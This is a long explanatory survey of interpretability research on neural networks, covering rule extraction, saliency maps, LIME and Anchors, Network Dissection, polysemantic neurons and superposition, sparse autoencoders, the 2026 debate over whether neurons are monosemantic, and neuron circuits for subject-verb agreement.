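These figures are impressive, but a rule that always predicts "off" would already be right about 90% of the time, because the output for a given digit should be on for about one picture in ten. Rules of very different lengths can also get the same complexity score. A 3-of-9 rule scores 0.06 in the digit network, where the final layer has 128 inputs. A 30-of-60 rule, which few people would call short, gets the same score in the clothing network, where the final layer has 1,024.

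The conditions in these rules also refer to neurons in the layer below, the layer that the method described worst. The rules can disagree with the network on unusual inputs, too. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 images of digits so that the network got every one wrong, and the rules still classified 376 correctly. That may be useful as a defence against such attacks, but it means the rules and the network disagreed on at least 376 of the images.

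For one network, no rules of any complexity described the final layer accurately. The researchers had trained its lower layers as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without labels, and then trained only the final layer to recognise digits. The paper's abstract lists autoencoders among the successes, but its results section reports this failure. This is only one network, but of those tested it is the most similar to a shared pre-trained network, whose representations also form before anyone chooses a task. Short rules for a final layer may depend on training all the layers below it for the same task.

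### Explaining one prediction

Many researchers stopped trying to describe the whole network and asked why it gave one answer. For images, the usual result is a saliency map, which marks the pixels that matter most to the answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a category's score would change if each pixel's value rose slightly. In a ReLU network, these numbers are the weights in the formula for the linear region that contains the image. The map therefore displays the weights at one end point of Aytekin's exact tree.

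A gradient can miss an input that matters. Suppose a score equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would fall to 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black picture, to the actual input. It then multiplies this average by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a baseline of 0, the average gradient in this example is 0.5, so the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole score.

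Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation by replacing all negative values with zero while working backwards through the ReLU neurons. GradCAM uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, which gives a coarser map of regions.

LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies with random parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum g that predicts the model's output f from the parts that remain. The fit minimises:

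Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,  where π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²)

D(z) is the distance between copy z and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, so copies that resemble the original get the most weight. LIME also limits the number of parts in the sum, to ten in the researchers' image example. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

Such an explanation can reveal a serious fault in a model. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier (not a neural network) to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time. When they applied LIME to one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned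 a quirk of the data, which its accuracy score did not reveal.

LIME can also show whether an image network recognised a kite by the sky behind it, because anyone can see whether the patches it marks as important are sky. But the result applies only to that photograph, and LIME can test only properties that depend on which patches are removed. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro, whose predictions no set of patches can explain.

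In 2018 the same three researchers introduced Anchors, which also explains one prediction, but with an if-then rule. It looks for a few conditions that nearly always keep the model's answer the same, say 95% of the time, however the rest of the input varies. For a message classified as spam, the rule might be that if a message contains both "prize" and "click", the model calls it spam. Anchors tests rules on samples and allows some exceptions, so it doesn't have to prove that a rule always holds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that its rules apply around a single input and don't describe the network's behaviour as a whole.

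### Do saliency maps depend on the network?

A saliency map that outlines the bird in a photograph can look convincing even if it reflects nothing the network has learned, because the outline is already in the photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compares the new maps with the original. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map even with every layer randomised. Integrated gradients fell in between. The bird stayed visible after several rounds, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original almost at once.

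For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network had learned nothing about what a 0 looks like. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so a person could easily mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output closely resembled the maps from guided backpropagation. Such maps can't help find a fault in a network, because a faulty network would produce nearly the same map.

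*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the first test depends on the task. Its pictures contain more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and only one of them determines the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those it produced for a random network. The task may matter because a picture of a single bird contains little to highlight except the bird. The result weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't make visual inspection any safer. Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image transformer, whose maps passed. Passing is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses a pixel.

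### Rules for transformers

Two projects from 2025 returned to rules that cover many inputs. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) works with one layer at a time and does not substitute rules through the layers. For each neuron and each class, it finds the activation threshold with the highest purity. Purity is the share of the class's examples at or above the threshold plus the share of all other examples below it. A perfect neuron scores 2, and an uninformative one scores about 1. The method keeps the best neurons for each class, records which combinations of them are on, and uses a decision tree to shorten the list of rules.

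Geng and colleagues extracted rules from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with six layers and about 66 million weights, fine-tuned to label tweets as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. They kept 15 neurons per emotion. Rules from the first layer were right 38.9% of the time, and rules from the sixth were right 80.58% of the time, compared with 80.59% for the model. The sixth layer required 114 rules, each with about four to six conditions.

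The near-tie in accuracy does not establish that the rules are faithful to the network. Two classifiers that are each right about 80.6% of the time could still disagree on up to 39% of tweets. The rules also refer to neurons in the last layer, after most of the network's computation is done. Odense and d'Avila Garcez had similar success with the final layers of image networks.

To link the rules to words, Geng and colleagues hid words in the tweets and checked which ones switched a rule off. For the main sadness rule in the sixth layer, these included "sad", "lost" and "depression", whereas in the first two layers they were mostly words such as "the" and "I". The researchers then used the word-based version of the rules to find sad tweets. It scored 0.499 on F1, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are sad with the share of sad tweets that are flagged. If both shares were half,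 the score would be 0.5. An existing dictionary of emotional words scored 0.297, so the neurons provided better words. Translating the rules into words seems to have lost most of their precision, although the paper gives no F1 score for the original rules.

*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. At each word, a head gives that word and the earlier ones weights that add up to 1, and combines information from them in those proportions. The researchers write rules for features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in a layer's activations, rather than for neurons. They ask which words in the text activate each feature of a head's output.

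An earlier word's effect on a feature depends on two scores. The value score measures how strongly the earlier word pushes the feature up or down, and the attention score measures how much attention the current word gives to the earlier one. When both are high, the result is a skip-gram rule. For example, one feature becomes active at "then" if "If" appears anywhere before it.

An absence rule describes what stops a feature from activating. For example, one feature activates at "com" after "://", near the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" also appears. The value score of "twitter" is almost zero (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"), so it barely suppresses the feature directly. But its attention score is higher, and because attention weights add up to 1, it takes attention away from "://". People who study a feature by reading the texts that activate it most would probably miss this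 rule, because those texts don't contain "twitter".

Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples of this type.

Each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of input features, because the earlier and current words can each involve any of 24,576 features. The researchers used the two scores to narrow these pairs down to 10,000 and then ranked them. In a sample of 100 features per head, about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The rules worked best in the early layers. Later layers needed more rules, and even then the rules worked less well.

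Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test was fairly easy. The rules had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that did not activate it at all. A rule that is too broad still does well, because random texts seldom resemble the real cases closely enough for the rule to match them by mistake. The test also did not account for how active the feature was.

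Absence rules could account for some of the remaining errors. The paper gives two figures for the share of first-layer features with a suppressing word, over a quarter and over a third, and the share rises in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that match a skip-gram rule also contain something that suppresses the feature. Adding a suppressing word to the start of a text lowered the feature's activation, and each extra copy lowered it further.

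None of these figures measures how much of GPT-2's behaviour the rules cover, because the rules predict when attention features are active, not which word the model produces next. The conditions refer directly to words only in the first layer. In later layers they refer to other features, which need their own descriptions. Each head has a dictionary of 2,048 features, so at 100 rules per feature the 144 heads would need about 29 million rules. These would still leave out the MLP blocks, which contain all of GPT-2's neurons.

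## Does a single neuron in a large network stand for one thing?

Rules about hidden neurons are useful only if each neuron has a meaning that can be stated in a few words. Researchers who studied neurons in AlexNet and its successors disagreed about whether they had such meanings. By 2023 much of the field believed that most didn't, but several studies reopened the question in late 2026. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, because the inputs that activate a neuron can suggest a very different meaning from the effect of its output on the rest of the network.

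### Pictures that activate a neuron

The simplest way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most. In convolutional layers, researchers usually treat all the neurons that share one set of weights as a single neuron, and this section does the same. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) collected the nine pictures that most activated each neuron they examined in a network much like AlexNet. They then ran the network's operations backwards from the neuron to the pixels to see which part of each picture had caused the activation.

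Second-layer neurons responded to corners and edges, third-layer neurons to textures, fourth-layer neurons to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer neurons to whole objects. The backward step was sometimes essential. The pictures for one fifth-layer neuron seemed to have nothing in common until the reconstruction highlighted the grass in the background.

Another technique makes a picture starting from random pixels. It computes how the neuron's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats. Like the nine pictures, the result shows only what the neuron responds to most strongly.

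In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) had already given a reason to doubt that the pictures that most activate a neuron show what it stands for. They compared those pictures with the ones that scored highest on a random weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, and the two sets looked equally coherent. If any random mixture of neurons seems to have a meaning, the apparent meaning of a single neuron does not distinguish it from a mixture.

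### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this with a score instead of judging by eye. They assembled pictures that people had labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, and marked the regions of every picture where the activation was above it. They then compared these regions with the regions labelled for each concept:

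score = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

If a neuron marks 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 600, with 300 pixels in common, the score is 300/1,300, or 0.23. Any neuron that scored above 0.04 for a concept counted as a detector for it. This threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal size can pass it by overlapping on just 8% of each region. A neuron could also score above 0.04 for several concepts, but the researchers kept only its best match. The method therefore measures whether a neuron matches a concept, without checking that it matches only one.

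Bau and colleagues compared neurons with random mixtures of neurons by rotating a layer's representation. Suppose one neuron outputs x for lamps and another outputs y for wheels. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2, so each new number depends on both lamps and wheels. If the next layer first reverses the rotation, the network gives the same answers. The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls.

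This is good evidence that individual neurons are special, at least in that layer. One likely reason is that the network applies its curve to each neuron separately, so training affects the neurons' own directions differently from mixtures of them. However, the test compared neurons only with random directions. In 2025, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to interpret.

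Raters also checked the labels by looking at the 15 pictures that most activated each neuron and judging whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. They accepted a description written by a person for 194 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, or 76%. Among those 194, they accepted the automatic label for 71%, compared with 91% for human descriptions in a second round. In the first layer, the automatic labels suited only 37% of the neurons that people could describe, largely because the list of concepts had few names for simple visual patterns.

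### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported the best-known readable neuron in a language model in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's activations to separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and noticed that the classifier relied mostly on one unit.

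A threshold on this unit alone classified about 92.3% of the film reviews correctly, compared with about 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a high value while the network generated text, it wrote favourable reviews, and at a low value it wrote unfavourable ones. This is stronger evidence than a set of matching examples because it shows that the network's output depends on the unit. However, the unit attracted attention because it was so clear, so the result is little evidence about the other 4,095.

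### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars in InceptionV1, an image network that Google introduced in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported it in *Zoom In* (2020), an account of their attempt to understand InceptionV1 neuron by neuron.

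They also described a connection between layers that seemed to explain such mixtures. One layer had a clear car detector, which combined wheels, windows and other car parts. In the next layer, the information about cars appeared to spread over several neurons that mainly responded to dogs. The researchers suggested that the network stored car information in these neurons because it is seldom needed for pictures of dogs.

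Language models presented a further problem, because a neuron's apparent meaning could change with the text used to study it. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most activated BERT's neurons in several collections of text. A neuron's top sentences often shared an obvious theme within one collection, but the theme was different in another collection.

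They gave two causes for the illusion. Each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and sentences with similar representations tend to resemble each other. The few sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be similar, whether or not the direction has a meaning. Random mixtures of BERT's neurons produced the same illusion, and the same causes could explain why random mixtures looked meaningful to Szegedy and colleagues.

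### Superposition

One proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activations and letting the patterns overlap. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to draw.

Suppose that two neurons have to represent three concepts, and that their activations can be positive or negative. We can place the concepts at 120 degrees to each other:

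- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- kite: (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect a cat, a later neuron multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the cat direction, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The same procedure works for cars and kites:

| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Kite reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
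| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kite | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single concept comes through perfectly. A cat alone gives the other two detectors totals of −0.5, which the last step turns into zero. Two concepts at once come through at half strength, and all three together cancel out.

The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only when the concepts are rare. If each one appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures with any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, that share rises to 57%. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained, which represented only the most important concepts when concepts were common and represented more of them as they became rarer.

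In the example, neuron 1 responds to all three concepts and neuron 2 to two of them. We could rotate all three directions together by any angle, which would change what each neuron responds to but leave every reading the same. If large networks work like this, the mix of concepts that any one neuron responds to is largely arbitrary, and studying neurons one at a time can teach us little.

A neuron can also be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it. For instance, a network might have enough neurons for all its concepts but represent them along rotated directions, like the rotated lamps and wheels above.

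*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives another case. Four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each have a different correct next word, and the model has only one neuron, which is either on or off. Training penalises a language model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct word. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three words in the other contexts, so the average penalty is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no directions overlap.

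### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are patterns over many neurons, researchers can try to find the patterns and study those instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It takes the list x of a layer's activations and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, usually called a feature, and b is a fixed list of numbers. Each f is zero or positive and measures how strongly the feature is active on this input. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f values, so most of them end up at zero. In the example with two neurons, a successful dictionary would contain the directions for cat, car and kite. The penalty can distort the result, however. If cats and cars often occurred together, a single "cat and car"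 direction with f = 1 would incur a smaller penalty than two directions with f = 1 each.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion lists of activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features. One neuron in the transformer responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, whereas features responded to things like Arabic script or base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. When the researchers held a feature at a high value, the model generated that kind of text.

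The number of features for something like base64 depends on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features there was one for base64, and with 4,096 there were three. Two of these mainly covered letters and digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes readable text. A larger dictionary can show distinctions that researchers would not have looked for, but there is no obvious size at which to stop.

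To check whether the features came from the text alone, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the new features responded to single words, and nobody could make sense of most of the others. The researchers also compared two transformers trained from different random weights. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other transformer, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Both results suggest the features reflect something the models learned.

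An autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out part of the activations, and the missing part can matter a great deal. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the effect in larger language models by replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction. The models then usually predicted text about as well as models trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### The low scores of 2023

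Two scores from 2023 were a major reason researchers turned away from neurons. In the one-layer model, a person rated how well they could explain individual neurons and features on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tested every neuron in the largest GPT-2 model. Their program showed GPT-4 some passages with a neuron's activations and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the activations word by word, and the program scored the description by comparing the predictions with the real values. By the study's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. A low score can result from a poor description or a poor prediction as well as from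 an uninterpretable neuron, so 1.7% is closer to a lower limit than to an estimate.

Other work was more encouraging. According to a forum summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in an ordinary transformer. When Anthropic's researchers changed the function that each neuron applies to its input, the share rose to 60% with no loss of performance. They warned that the change might have hidden other concepts more deeply, but the result showed that the share of readable neurons depends on a network's design. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which used probes limited to a few neurons at a time, also found differences between layers. Early layers spread many concepts over combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single concept.

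### Cammarata's challenge

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, withdrew its explanation of the car and dog neurons. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence from InceptionV1 and that superposition was the wrong explanation for its messy neurons.

Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata then trained new versions of the network with design improvements that became common later, mostly intended to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were now easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore can't have made the original layer unreadable.

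Cammarata also varied the size of the improved network by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is evidence against the idea that networks respond to a shortage of neurons by mixing unrelated concepts, since the small versions should then have mixed them the most.

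The connection from cars to dogs also gets a new interpretation. If the network had stored cars among the dog neurons, a later neuron would need to combine those neurons in the right proportions to recover the car. Cammarata reports that no later neuron does this, and knows of no published example of the pattern other than the one in *Zoom In*.

The original neurons are still hard to read. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its old design, the deep layers were messy again. But the most confusing neurons had apparently spread from one concept into neighbouring ones, which the essay calls recursive generalisation. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

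Citing preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata puts the share of "neuron poles" with a single main job at about 90%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so each neuron has two. The 90% includes poles that also do minor jobs close to the main one. Around 7% of poles do two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4% are unexplained. The 90% figure does not apply to whole neurons. If the two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons, and even those neurons could stand for two different things, one for each pole.

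### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what each neuron contributes to a model's output, as well as what activates it.

In a transformer, each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers for every word, called the residual stream. In many recent models, a neuron computes two weighted sums from this list, g and u, and its activation is:

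a = u · g / (1 + e^(−g))

The part that depends on g works as a gate. If g is 3 and u is −2, the activation a is about −5.7. If g is −3 and u is still −2, the gate is nearly closed and a is only about 0.3. The neuron then adds a · w to the residual stream, where w is a list of numbers fixed by training. Whatever the input, the neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of w.

Shone and Dunlap put w into words using the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Elie's *J-space, open models* describes the method as changing the residual stream slightly at one layer and recording how the final layer's output changes. Averaging over many texts gives the earlier layer's typical influence on the final one, and the model's output weights convert that influence into words.

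One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both texts, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) released a database of automatic descriptions of what activates each neuron in this model, and the description of this neuron does not mention "John".

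Their first finding is that such a contribution is seldom a mixture. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons do respond to unrelated inputs, but this result means that those inputs usually lead to one recognisable contribution.

They also examined whether a contribution means the same thing throughout the model. Earlier studies had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, so a description of w might hold only near the neuron's own layer. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Neurons in early and late layers can therefore be described in the same terms, which makes it easier to follow a computation from one to the other.

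The third finding is that researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. For the capital of Australia, one would expect to find neurons for concepts such as Australia, capitals and Canberra. The need to change many neurons agrees with the older view that facts are spread across a network. But if the neurons' link to related concepts holds widely, a distributed representation can still have parts that people can interpret, as in Hinton's family-tree network.

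The J-lens also has limits. *MicroLens* (2026) warns that decoding a list of numbers into words doesn't show whether or how much the model uses those numbers. Shone and Dunlap partly address this by switching neurons off. Reading contributions as words can also hide ambiguity. If a neuron added "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about loans, the lens might record a single contribution, though most people would count two concepts.

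In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested whether readable neurons are useful. They chose neurons based on what activates each one and what it contributes, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

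### What counts as one thing

The published figures differ enormously, partly because each study set a different test:

| Study | Network | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | Raters accept a description of the 15 strongest pictures | 76% of neurons |
| *Anthropic's SoLU* | Ordinary transformer | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% of neurons |
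| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | A person rates the explanation out of 14 | Median of 0 |
| Bills and colleagues | Largest GPT-2 | GPT-4 predicts activations from a description | 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | An audit finds one main job | About 90% of poles |

The networks also differ, so the table doesn't show whether better models or easier tests explain the results. Running Bills and colleagues' test on Qwen3-32B, or Cammarata's audit on GPT-2, would help distinguish these explanations.

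Whether a neuron has "one main job" also depends on how finely one divides concepts. Cammarata acknowledges this with the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which could count as one thing or two. The essay treats why things share a neuron as more important than how many do. That is reasonable, but it gives the auditor a lot of freedom, because almost any two things have some connection. Cats' faces and the fronts of cars, for instance, both have two round shapes above a horizontal one.

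In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reduce this freedom by grouping a neuron's activations according to which parts of the network cause them and which parts use them. They call each group a mode. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They also agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

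### Weak activations

Most methods describe a neuron by its strongest activations. Network Dissection used only the top 0.5%. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%, which gives some justification for concentrating there. (How many neurons a single prediction needs is a separate question, although Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons do as well as autoencoder features in this respect.)

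A neuron's role is harder to describe precisely when weak activations are included. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. By this account, weak activations tend to add related topics rather than unrelated ones, so the neuron's role could still be described. In samples examined more closely, and counting only strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of the mixtures were not arbitrary.

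However, a weak activation may differ from a strong one in more than strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one list of numbers that produced four different behaviours when added to a language model's activations at four strengths. A neuron also adds one fixed list at varying strengths, so in principle its effect could change in the same way. But Hewitt trained the list specifically to do this, so the experiment does not establish that ordinary neurons behave like it.

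### Dependence on the text

The BERT illusion is a reason to test any description on a different kind of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection to Cammarata's essay and its companion, both from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work. testingthewaters proposes tests on nonsense text, on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Unexpected behaviour is most likely in such cases, so a description that holds only for ordinary text would fail where people most need it.

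Tigges and colleagues found that another model, given a neuron's description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The comparison was with random text, which makes this an easy test, like the one in Friedman and colleagues' study of attention features. In a more demanding test, a program used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion words and word fragments of existing text. This shows that the descriptions apply beyond the texts they came from. The test cannot find activating inputs that a description leaves out, because the program writes its passages from the description.

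Some of a neuron's apparent selectivity may come from the model's design. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, like Kimi K2.5, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each word to a few blocks of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that neurons in two other models of this type looked unusually selective only on the words the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers grouped the same words with a standard clustering method instead, so much of the selectivity came from the sorting. The researchers have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and it would not affect the estimate of 90%, because Qwen3-32B has no router. They plan to test that estimate in a separate labelling study.

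### Where superposition might remain

Researchers at Anthropic have not settled on one view. Three months before Shone and Dunlap's study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still described neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in ways that depend on context.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, which could reconcile some of the findings. Linsefors reasons that overlap everywhere would create too much noise, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. In the largest GPT-2, for example, 307,200 neurons all add to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, where at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to each other. Most of the neurons' contributions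 must therefore overlap with others, even if every neuron has a single clear meaning.

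## How many neurons does it take to explain one prediction?

Even if most neurons have one main function, as Cammarata estimates, a prediction can depend on too many of them for anyone to follow. Reading descriptions of 100,000 neurons at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours, and the reader would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

Researchers count the neurons in two ways. Circuit size is the number of neurons sufficient to produce one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are". The per-token count is the number of neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or word fragment) so that its loss rises by no more than a fixed amount. Loss is the average −ln p penalty over ordinary text, so this count covers everything the model predicts. The two counts can differ by a factor of a thousand.

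### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons. They used pairs of sentence openings, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", and "The secretary near the cars", which should continue with "has". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it computes probabilities. Arora and colleagues measured the gap m between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms.

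To test a circuit, they ablated all the neurons outside it, which here means replacing each activation with its average over a set of sentences. They then calculated two scores, where m₀ is the gap with every neuron ablated:

faithfulness = (m with everything outside the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

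Suppose the full model has a gap of 4 and m₀ is 0. If the circuit alone produces a gap of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If ablating only the circuit leaves a gap of 0.4, its completeness is 0.1. Despite the name, completeness should be low, because a high value means that neurons outside the circuit can produce much of the gap without it.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two. The counts exclude the attention layers, which keep running as usual.

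Many of the neurons in one of these circuits had a role that made sense. At the noun and the word after it, they were mostly middle-layer neurons that track whether the noun is plural. At the last word before the verb, they were late-layer neurons related to the verb's form. The automatic descriptions were less helpful. One neuron was described as responding to direct references to objects or concepts, and the researchers had to read the texts that activated it to learn that it responded to plural English subjects.

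Circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because the competing circuits were made of the numbers that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer. Circuits made of the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than those.

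### Finding the neurons that matter

Ablating neurons one at a time would take too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, moving a neuron's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other. This took ten backward passes, and the circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder features.

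A newer method, RelP, removed that difference with a single backward pass. It scores a neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient of m. If a neuron outputs 3 for "secretaries" and 1 for "secretary", and m rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

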